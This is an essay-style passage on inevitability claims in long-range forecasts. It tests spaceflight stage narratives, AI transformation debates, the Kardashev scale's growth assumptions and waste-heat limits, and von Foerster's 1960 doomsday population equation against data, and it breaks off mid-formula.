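# Inevitability narratives in long-range technology forecasts and how to test them

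## What a claim of inevitability asserts

An inevitability narrative is a forecast that presents an outcome, usually the last of several stages, as certain to happen whatever people choose. Forecasters have written such narratives about economic growth, energy use and the settlement of space. Many recent ones concern artificial intelligence (AI) and the point at which it might exceed human ability in every field. They usually include a list of stages, a growth curve used to date them, a mechanism that drives the process, and an argument that nobody can stop it.

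Human spaceflight illustrates the stages. In March 1952 the American magazine *Collier's* began a series in which the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and several co-authors described the future of space travel. A winged, reusable rocket ship would make trips to orbit routine, crews would then build a large space station, and expeditions would follow to the Moon and later to Mars. The magazine told its readers that engineers already had the specifications for the ship and the station and lacked only "time (about ten years), money and authority" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Collier's*, 2012).

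### Four claims in one forecast

A forecast of this kind can contain up to four claims:

- arrival: the outcome will come;
- order: it will come after the listed stages, in that sequence;
- date: it will come by a stated time;
- no choice: it will come regardless of what people decide.

Each can be true or false separately, as spaceflight shows. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, the Soviet Union launched the first space station, Salyut, in April 1971, and the American space shuttle first flew in 1981. The ship, the station and the Moon landing all arrived, but in the reverse of the expected order, and nobody has yet gone to Mars. The station came about nine years later than *Collier's* had suggested, and the reusable ship about nineteen.

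The order failed because of a political choice. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) recounts that most people at NASA regarded a space station as "the next logical step" after Project Mercury, the first American programme to put a person in space. Clinton Brown, who led a group of mathematically minded engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, disagreed. He argued that the Soviet Union had bigger rockets and could probably put up a station sooner, so the United States should aim for something harder at which it might come first. In late 1959 a NASA committee still recommended, with two members dissenting, that a crewed station and other interim programmes come before a lunar landing. President Kennedy superseded that plan in May 1961, when he committed the country to a landing within the decade. Robert Gilruth, whose group was running Mercury, was aghast because it had flown only one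 American, for fifteen minutes, three weeks earlier.

The Moon landing, supposedly the later stage, then helped to bring about the space station, supposedly the earlier one. The Soviet government approved a crash programme for the Salyut station in February 1970 as a response to the Moon landing, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. The programme used the hull of a military station that had been in development since 1966, and flew it about two years before the military version would have been ready. Some station would therefore probably have flown in the 1970s anyway. The arrival of a station was fairly robust, but the order of the stages and their dates depended on what the people involved wanted at the time.

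*Collier's* did not make the no-choice claim. It was campaigning for "money and authority", which a government can withhold. Von Braun was not firmly attached to the order either. Michael Neufeld, in a chapter of a NASA volume on the agency's first fifty years, notes that von Braun's early plan for a Mars expedition did not use the station, whose orbit lay in the wrong plane. Von Braun took it for granted that a station would come first. Yet Neufeld also concludes that the sequence of shuttle, station, Moon and Mars became a common assumption among space advocates and helped shape NASA's planning from 1969 to 2004. A list of stages can thus influence what an agency proposes long after events have departed from its order.

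### Determinism, convergence, path dependence and lock-in

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) describes its simplest form as the belief that "if x, then y". Critics of a technology hold this view as often as enthusiasts do. People who say social media will connect the world disagree with people who say it will destroy democracy, but both groups assume that the technology determines the outcome.

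Few scholars accept the label. Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that academics use it mainly as a term of criticism. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner did describe technology as something close to an autonomous force. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied individual inventions closely and found people with rival ideas, many dead ends, and no way to tell in advance what form the bicycle would take. Dafoe observes that researchers usually find choice when they study individual decisions and pattern when they study centuries. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, which seems fair. This means that a detailed history of one invention cannot refute a claim about the long run, nor can a smooth long-run trend show that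 any particular decision was forced.

Determinism is much more popular outside universities. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary uses the US senator Bernie Sanders as an example. Sanders treats a transformation by AI as something everyone agrees on, but argues that a shorter working week and higher taxes on the wealthy could prevent the worst results for workers. He therefore treats the technology's arrival as inevitable, but not its effects. Many political speeches about AI do the same, so it helps to ask exactly which outcome a speaker calls inevitable.

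Three further terms describe how an outcome comes about. Convergence means that different starting points or routes lead to the same result. In the Apollo Moon landings, for example, the main ship waited in lunar orbit while a small lander went down, which saved a great deal of weight. Hansen traces this idea to Yuri Kondratyuk in Russia in 1916, to H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948, and to two American teams around 1960, one at Langley and one at the Vought company. The Langley engineers always maintained that they had not known of any of the others. When people keep reaching the same answer independently, the problem probably favours that answer.

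Path dependence means that early, possibly accidental events change which result is reached. Apollo also offers examples. Engineers had worked on single-person space planes and on capsules that would land under a paraglider, but the race to the Moon pushed both aside. According to Popular Science's *How Apollo Didn't Go to the Moon and Other Stories*, NASA's choices almost always closed off routes that spaceflight might have taken.

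Lock-in is a state in which switching to an alternative has become too difficult or expensive, even if the alternative is better. Dafoe mentions American cities, where a dense centre for pedestrians is hard to create once builders have spread the city out for cars. Lock-in is easy to mistake for inevitability because there is little choice left in such a city today, though there may have been plenty eighty years ago.

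There is disagreement about how common path dependence is. Dafoe suspects that people overstate it, because some technologies were simply much more workable than their rivals. Dafoe's example is the training method behind modern neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and once it was, any of a great many people could have found them. On this argument, a breakthrough arrives within a rough time window, and no one person is indispensable to it. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Some technologies also do have to come before others. As Dafoe says, it is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal power. A Moon landing, however, turned out not to need a space station first.

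### Probability, necessity and the missing date

A single failure is enough to refute a claim of necessity but not a forecast of 95%, though the two can sound nearly alike. A forecaster who gives 95% to each of a hundred unrelated events has done well if about five fail to happen. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone who starts at exactly 100% also cannot lower that estimate when bad news comes in, as someone who starts at 95% can.

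The more important difference concerns choice. A claim that an outcome is inevitable says that its probability is 1 under every course of action open to people. An overall forecast is an average across those courses of action, each weighted by how likely people are to take it:

P(outcome) = Σ P(choice) × P(outcome | choice)

The claim that an outcome is very likely is separate from the claim that no one can change it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose governments have a 95% chance of permitting a project that is certain to succeed if they permit it and cannot happen if they do not. The project then has a 95% chance of success, yet the outcome depends entirely on their decision. Conversely, an earthquake may have a 30% chance of striking a region within some period, and no policy will change that chance.

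As an alternative to determinism, boyd proposes asking how a new technology shifts the odds, which does not imply that anything could happen. A sensible doctor talks about chemotherapy this way, because the treatment makes some futures more likely and others less likely, and how much depends on the patient.

Leaving out the date creates a different problem. Waiting can never refute a claim that something will come eventually, because its defender can always ask for more time. (A single instance can refute a claim that something will never come, but waiting cannot confirm it.) The computer scientist Vernor Vinge came close to an undated claim in 1983, when he argued that a technological singularity, a point past which human affairs would change beyond recognition, was more certain than the technical process that would produce it. An undated forecast may still be true, but it is of little use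 for making decisions, because preparing for 2030 is different from preparing for 2300.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI poses to human survival. They conclude that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. They also found that hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money or politics on which AI depends, and that many assumed its abilities would rise steadily. They are right to criticize these omissions, but their conclusion about proof is too sweeping. One of the papers argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, which will be disproven if AI hasn't done so by then. Several others cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. That estimate is harder to judge alone, but it can be scored along with other forecasts from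 the same source.

### A short lineage

People were ordering history into stages long before computers existed. Auguste Comte set out three stages of human thought in lectures published between 1830 and 1842, and Karl Marx described a succession of economic systems in 1859. The American historian Henry Adams added the idea of acceleration in essays of 1904 and 1909. The economist Walt Rostow published his stages of economic growth in 1960, and in 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their use of energy.

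The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines. Vinge followed in 1983 and 1993, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990, 2005 and 2024, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 with the book *Superintelligence*. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. Stages or accelerating curves are more common in these writings than a belief in necessity. Kardashev's scale, for example, is a classification, and *AI 2027* has two endings that depend on a decision.

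### Strong and weak believers, strong and weak sceptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, offers the most useful classification of the AI part of this literature. It groups people by whether they think advanced AI will transform society, regardless of whether they think it would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think it will, while sceptics doubt it, and each camp has a strong and a weak form.

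Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as certain. Fisher and Severini put Vinge and Kurzweil in this group, along with two company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Weak transformationalists regard it as likely. Fisher and Severini's example is Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that it would require current trends to continue and superintelligence to be technically feasible, neither of which was guaranteed. Weak sceptics accept fitting curves to long stretches of history but expect growth to level off. The leading case is Theodore Modis, who has fitted many such curves. Predicted ceilings need testing too. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited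 an analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

On this account, the camps differ over three questions that technical knowledge does not settle. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did. The second is how long a period a prediction can sensibly cover. The third is whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks it meets. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier and growth becomes self-reinforcing. On the same account, a transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three questions, and a strong transformationalist needs to be certain of all three.

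That overstates the burden somewhat. A machine that does most paid work would transform society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, and it could do so without exponential growth in technology as a whole. But the scheme separates how confident people are from which side they are on, which public debate rarely does. It also draws attention to assumptions that pass from one camp to another. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people conducting the surveys. Fisher and Severini infer that belief in the singularity entered the estimates through these respondents. The sampling problem is real, although it does not show how the respondents reasoned.

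The sceptical half of the scheme is less consistent. "Strong" means certain in the other half, but most of the strong sceptics are unwilling to predict. They are grouped with philosophers such as John Searle, who argued that a non-biological mind is impossible, and events can disprove a claim of impossibility just as they can a claim of necessity. This matters given the AI progress of 2026. Fisher and Severini quote Acemoglu's 2024 argument that systems that learn from humans will not do better than humans where good information on the desired outcome is lacking. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems and found algorithms that specialists had sought for decades. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so Acemoglu's qualification may still hold for work such as management, where success is hard to measure. But his argument has failed as a general limit on what machines trained on human work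 can do.

The same progress weakens the statement that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Whether a machine has a mind may remain a philosophical question, but people now test whether it can do a given piece of research. Searle's position remains defensible as a view about minds but gives little guidance about capabilities. This progress does not undermine Acemoglu's reluctance to forecast beyond ten years, because one fast year does not show that anyone can forecast thirty years ahead. Strong transformationalists have gained evidence for their claims about arrival and perhaps about dates, but none for the no-choice claim, since companies decided to build these systems and governments decided to let them.

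## The Kardashev scale and its assumption of steady growth

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. It is probably the best-known stage scale, an ordered list of levels through which a civilisation or technology supposedly passes. Its growth assumption is simple enough to check with a calculator. The radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced the scale in a 1964 paper on how civilisations might send each other information. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was then a few years old, and Kardashev wanted to know how strong a signal would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up.

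The answer was far more power than humanity had. As Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, explains, Kardashev concluded that only very advanced civilisations could broadcast to the universe at large, while younger ones like ours would have to listen. He distinguished three types:

| Type | Kardashev's description | Power |
|---|---|---|
| I | close to the technological level of Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² watts |
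| II | able to harness the energy of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| III | in possession of energy on the scale of its galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts |

The types gave astronomers an idea of what to look for. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) notes that a Type I civilisation might be almost undetectable from a distance, while Types II and III could produce strong signals or visible structures. Kardashev's example of Type II was a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's entire output.

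### From 1% a year to a date

Kardashev knew that these powers looked extravagant. To show that a civilisation could reach them, he assumed that humanity's energy use would keep growing by 1% a year. This is exponential growth, or growth at a constant percentage rate. At a yearly rate g, the time needed to get from power P₁ to power P₂ is

t = ln(P₂/P₁) / ln(1 + g)

Going from Type I to Type II multiplies power by 10¹⁴. At 1% growth a year, this takes ln(10¹⁴)/ln(1.01) = 32.24/0.00995, or about 3,240 years. Going from Type I to Type III multiplies power by 10²⁵ and takes about 5,790 years. Kardashev gave 3,200 and 5,800 years. He defended the assumption of steady growth in half a sentence, writing that he saw "no reasons why the tempo of increase in energy consumption should fall substantially" (quoted in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024).

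Other growth rates give very different dates:

| Growth per year | Years to Type II | Years to Type III |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,460 | 11,540 |
| 1% | 3,240 | 5,790 |
| 2% | 1,630 | 2,910 |
| 7% | 480 | 850 |

Doubling the growth rate from 1% to 2% halves the time needed to reach the power output of a star. Errors in the estimate of that output matter much less: if Kardashev had overestimated it by a factor of ten, the date at 1% growth would be only about 230 years earlier.

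The 7% rate in the last row comes from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who used it in 1975, when the data supported it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (Haqq-Misra and others, 2025) reports that growth has since slowed to around 2%. Someone extrapolating with correct arithmetic in 1975 could therefore have put Type II less than 500 years away, while someone doing the same today, starting from the present 20 terawatts, would put it about 1,550 years away.

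The order of the types needs no evidence, but the claim that growth will continue for thousands of years does. All three types are thresholds of power use, and growing power use passes the smaller thresholds first. Humans could land on the Moon without first building a space station, but they cannot reach 10²⁶ watts without first passing 10¹⁶.

### How Type I moved into the future

By Kardashev's definition, humanity was already at or near Type I in 1964. Most people who use the scale today believe humanity has not yet reached Type I, because they use a version that began with the astronomer Carl Sagan.

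In 1973 Sagan proposed finer steps, since the gaps between the types were so large. He set Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ and so on, and placed the civilisation of his day at about 0.7. Later writers put this into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Its base-10 logarithm is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6)/10 = 0.73.

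K is logarithmic, and each tenth of a point requires ten times as much power, so a K of 0.73 does not mean that the world uses nearly three quarters of the power of a Type I civilization. World energy use quadrupled between 1965 and 2024, which raised K from 0.67 to 0.73. Reaching 1.0, the threshold for Type I, would take another 500-fold increase.

Sagan's threshold is 2,500 times Kardashev's. Later authors added further requirements. In a 2008 book, the physicist Michio Kaku described a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the sunlight striking its planet and can perhaps manipulate the weather, control earthquakes and build cities on the ocean. Nielsen finds these ideas worthwhile but points out that none of them is in the 1964 paper. Kardashev's first type described the present so that astronomers could compare other civilisations with it, but the later versions made that type a goal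 and treated the present as a stage on the way to it.

### What sixty years of data can show

Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested the growth assumption on annual world energy use from 1965 to 2024, which rose from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts. Kardashev's 1% annual growth did not fit the record. The best-fitting rate was 2.01% a year, with a 95% range of 1.94% to 2.08%. Gurovich then fitted a straight line, in which the world adds 0.244 terawatts every year. Constant percentage growth and the straight line each accounted for 98.7% of the variation in the data. Their scores on a standard measure of how well each would predict new data differed by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 18, so the difference does not show which model is better.

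The exponential and the straight line diverge widely when extended. The exponential reaches Sagan's Type I in about 310 years, and the straight line in about 41,000. The exponential reaches the Sun's output around the year 3547, while the straight line takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Gurovich presents the rejection of the 1% rate as a falsification of the standard Kardashev model, but it is weak evidence against growth because the rate Kardashev cautiously chose was too low. Starting from Kardashev's estimate of 4 terawatts, 1% annual growth would have led to about 7 terawatts by 2024, roughly a third of what the world used.

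A much more important problem is that sixty years of good data cannot show whether energy use is growing by a constant percentage or a constant amount. The date of Type II depends almost entirely on which it is. Gurovich calls the growth "sub-exponential", but his own comparison does not support this. He also argues that a formula that rises every year cannot describe a record in which energy use sometimes fell, as in 2009 and 2020. But his straight line also rises every year, and either curve can describe the overall trend despite occasional falls.

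Average growth between the first and last years was 2.4%, above the fitted 2.01%, which suggests that the percentage rate was higher early on and has since declined. This is a hint in favour of the straight line. Data from the next few decades should help settle the question, because starting from the 2024 level, the exponential implies about 42 terawatts in 2060 and the straight line about 29. *2060* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used machine learning on economic, population and climate data to forecast energy use for that year, and its result is just under 30 terawatts. This is not independent confirmation of the straight line, since its model was trained on much the same history.

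Gurovich names his conundrum after the fact that neither curve leads to Type II in a physically sensible way. He rules out the exponential because of the heat it would produce, and describes the linear date as physically incoherent. That second judgement seems wrong. An absurdly distant date is a problem only for someone who already believes that a civilisation must reach Type II. Otherwise it just means that a civilisation growing in this way never will. (Gurovich's own remedy is to divide energy use by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, which does nothing to settle which curve is right.)

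Elsewhere he does accept that Type II may be out of reach, and offers this as a reason surveys have found no confirmed Dyson spheres. He acknowledges that the idea rests on six decades of data from one civilisation, and that a new technology or a move into space could restore faster growth. He also warns that the annual figures are not independent of one another, so the true uncertainty about the growth rate is wider than his range.

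### Heat as a limit on Earth

The physical objection to exponential growth, which does not depend on fitting curves, is that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet can only get rid of more heat by becoming warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how long energy use could grow exponentially on an Earth-like planet before the heat made it uninhabitable.

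At present the effect is tiny. World energy use, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam balance the incoming sunlight and the waste heat against the heat that the planet radiates away. The fractional rise in surface temperature is then

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / [(1 − A)S])^¼ − 1

where Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of the sunlight reaching the planet, and A the share of it that the planet reflects (about 0.3 for Earth). With Q growing by 1% a year from today's level, this formula gives a warming of about 2°C after 500 years, 12°C after 700 and 67°C after 900. Balbi and Lingam conclude that the planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. At 2% growth it would take about half as long.

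The model is deliberately simple, but its conclusion is hard to change by adjusting the details. At 1% annual growth, cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay the problem by about 230 years, because energy use would grow tenfold in that time. For the same reason, a tenfold error in the power of a star hardly moves the date of Type II. Solar power helps more because the sunlight would have arrived anyway, but it still adds some heat, mainly because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected.

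Even at Sagan's Type I level, the same formula gives a warming of nearly 6°C if people released the 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from reactors or fuels.

None of this rules out Type II, which would involve collecting energy in space. Balbi and Lingam see three broad possibilities for a species in this position: it collapses, it slows or stops its growth, or it expands beyond its planet. The third is an unstated assumption of Kardashev's calculation. For the sequence to continue, people would have to move most of their energy use off the Earth within several centuries. A smooth curve from Type I to Type II does not show that they would have to make this decision.

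### Ten versions of the next thousand years

Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked what kinds of society might exist in 1,000 years and how much energy each would use, rather than extending a curve. They began with a few basic alternatives for the economy (with or without scarcity), government (by one, few, all or none) and social structure (hierarchical or distributed). They combined these with alternatives for technology, threw out combinations that contradicted themselves and merged similar ones, which left ten worlds. The language model Claude drafted a description of each world. The researchers then edited the drafts and worked out what the inhabitants would need and build.

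Five of the ten societies end with zero growth, two of them after a collapse. One swings between growth and collapse. Four are still growing, at 0.12%, 0.26%, 0.35% and 0.98% a year. Only the fastest-growing society comes close to Kardashev's rate, and it is the only one to pass Sagan's Type I threshold or build parts of a Dyson sphere. In that scenario, a civilisation of sentient machines leaves Earth to its human inhabitants and spreads across the solar system.

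Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities and warn against reading anything into how often a feature appears, so five out of ten does not mean a 50% chance. Their energy figures also depend heavily on the assumption that each person uses 75 gigajoules per year, roughly today's world average, which means that a society's energy use grows only if its population does. They defend this by supposing that new demands and better efficiency will cancel out, which is possible but a large assumption to make about a thousand years. If they had assumed ten times as much energy use per person, growth would be higher in every scenario.

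The exercise can count against the claim that growth is necessary. Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe Kardashev's projection as resting on a myth of "inevitable growth", and several of the societies in their scenarios stop growing without any obvious contradiction. The scenarios also separate energy use from expansion into space, which popular versions of the scale join together. Seven of the ten societies extend at least as far as the asteroid belt, yet only one uses as much energy as a Type I civilisation. So a version in which people master their planet before moving out into the solar system could have the order wrong, even though Kardashev's power thresholds cannot be reached out of order.

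### From classification to timetable

Defenders of the scale reply that it was never a forecast. Ćirković (2016), in a review, describes it as a practical guide to what a search might find. He compares it to the work of Linnaeus, whose classification of species was useful even though Darwin later overturned his views about their origin. Planets, stars and galaxies are where matter and energy are concentrated, so they are sensible categories for astronomers whatever any particular civilisation does. Kardashev himself called his estimates "of no more than a tentative nature".

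This is a good defence of the three types. It also fits *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, which interprets each type as the most starlight a civilisation could collect within a given region of space. Such a limit does not imply that any civilisation will reach it. But the defence does not cover the 1% calculation, which was already in the 1964 paper, and even careful authors slip from defining the types to projecting growth. In the same review, Ćirković writes that, barring a global catastrophe, any reasonable projection of past growth leads "very soon" to Type I, at least by astronomical standards.

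In *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations* (1985), Kardashev argued that civilisations always face problems requiring ever greater activity. The abstract is milder than the title. It describes enormous construction projects as "likely", and Kardashev examined six possible scenarios for how civilisations evolve.

Others used the scale to predict dates. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) converts Kardashev's intervals into the years 5164 and 7764, and treats the growth of energy use as so robust that "we don't even need to understand the how or the why". But judging whether a trend of two centuries will last another thirty centuries requires knowing how and why energy use has grown.

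Forecasters have proposed more dates for Type I, since it is closer. According to Science Focus' *Kardashev Scale*, Kaku thinks humanity could reach it in 100 to 200 years. On Sagan's threshold, that would require energy use to grow about 3% to 6% a year, well above the recent average. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) gives a date of 2271, based on projections of nuclear and renewable energy. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study that extended a straight line through past values of K and arrived at the middle of the 24th century. They rightly object to this method because K is a logarithm, so a straight line in K assumes exponential growth in energy use. They forecast roughly linear growth in energy use to 2060, when K would be 0.7474, and think Type I may take millennia if nothing changes. These forecasters use much the same historical data and disagree mainly about the shape of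 the curve. Gurovich's test suggests that the data can't yet show which shape is right.

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) suggests that a proposed physical law drives civilisations up the Kardashev scale. Under this law, systems supplied with energy follow the paths that dissipate it fastest. The researchers applied a voltage to silver particles in alcohol, and the particles assembled into chains that conducted electricity and gave off heat. When the researchers connected two samples side by side, usually only one formed a lasting chain, because it used up the voltage that the other needed. They take this as support for the law. The experiment neatly demonstrates competition between two small vials, but it is very thin evidence about civilisations, and the researchers acknowledge that physicists still dispute the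 law itself.

Technology companies have also adopted the scale. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted them to meet AI-driven demand for data. SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a phrase repeated in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). That notice, dated February 4, opened the application to public comment but did not approve it. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for putting satellites into orbit and the bond that operators post as a guarantee.

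The phrase "first step" overstates how much energy the satellites would use. Even if each of the million satellites used a full megawatt, together they would use one terawatt, about a twentieth of what the world uses now and one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output. That would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's formula from 0.730 to 0.733.

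## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

The exponential curve that Kardashev assumed gives a finite number for every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity on a specific date. The most famous such date is Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population was predicted to become infinite.

The date came from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician in Austria, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds a sense of stagecraft throughout the article. But the mathematics was serious. Von Foerster and his students collected 24 estimates of world population over about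 two thousand years and looked for a simple law that fitted them.

### The doomsday equation

Demographers often assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes denser. This leads to logistic growth, which slows towards a ceiling, and the logistic curve had described fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A large enough coalition of people resembles a single player in a game against nature, and more people may make it a stronger player. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

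dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. If k is 1, growth is proportional to the square of the population:

dN/dt = N²/C

Dividing both sides by N² turns this into a statement about 1/N:

d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls in a straight line eventually reaches zero, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. If t₀ is the date on which that happens, then

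N = C/(t₀ − t)

Suppose 64 years remain before the curve reaches infinity. The population doubles in the first 32 years, again in the next 16, and then in 8, 4, 2 and 1. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number fit into the 64 years. Under exponential growth, by contrast, every doubling takes the same amount of time. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria that double every few hours while conditions stay ideal.

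The best fit to the 24 estimates was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The exponent was so close to 1 that the simple version above is nearly exact, and the population's doubling time is about half the time left. (The article prints a factor of 0.445, but its own constants give 0.503.)

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but its error of plus or minus five and a half years was too large to identify a particular day. The exact day was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

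### How well the curve did

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, in billions. The growth columns show the average yearly rate over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
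| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The formula forecast population well for three decades. It beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). If anything, its figures were too low. It gives 4.7 billion for 1987, when about 5 billion people were alive. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists an article he wrote that year, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, which is about when the curve overtook it.

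Growth rates showed the forecast failing earlier than the population total did. The actual rate matched the formula's in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the population grew only 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.4%. The total stayed above the curve for another decade only because growth in the 1960s had exceeded the formula's rate. Anyone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought the forecast was holding up very well, although the acceleration it depended on had already stopped.

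Even if the date were 2032, the latest the error range allows, the formula would put today's population at about 33 billion. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

The forecast failed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that humanity is probably having too few children to replace itself. (The population can keep growing for some time anyway, because so many people are young.)

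### What von Foerster expected

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". His equation didn't, but the article ended by urging people to do so. Von Foerster and his students wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult.

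The forecast was also explicitly conditional. According to the article's subtitle, the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine added that the calculation assumed no nuclear war or similar disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. *Doomsday* therefore predicted an event and gave it a very precise date, but rejected the claim that nobody had a choice.

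It is harder to establish how seriously von Foerster took the date. Javier Birchenall reassessed the article for *Science* in autumn 2026 under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) says that Birchenall does justice to the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but misses the joke. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, and says von Foerster's larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

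Rocha's testimony is good evidence about what von Foerster thought. But the article called for population control without predicting it, and von Foerster defended his calculations in the letters pages of *Science* without ever suggesting he wasn't serious. Nobody involved expected infinitely many people, but the article expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with a growing population for at least three more generations. That forecast has held up fairly well so far, since food production has mostly kept pace.

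MacEachern found a letter in von Foerster's papers that explains more about the cause of population growth than the equation does. In November 1960, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to him that women would soon solve overpopulation if the law let them decide how many children to have. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. The high birth rate of 1960 resulted partly from laws and poor contraception, both of which could change.

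### A refit with another date

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits well, but only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

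This undermines one of the most striking passages in *Doomsday*, where von Foerster and his students calculated that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted the date to within 110 years. With Yakovenko's data, a forecaster who used the curve from before 1700 would have been about eleven centuries out. (Estimates of early populations are rough, and the two studies used different ones.)

For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak:

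N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

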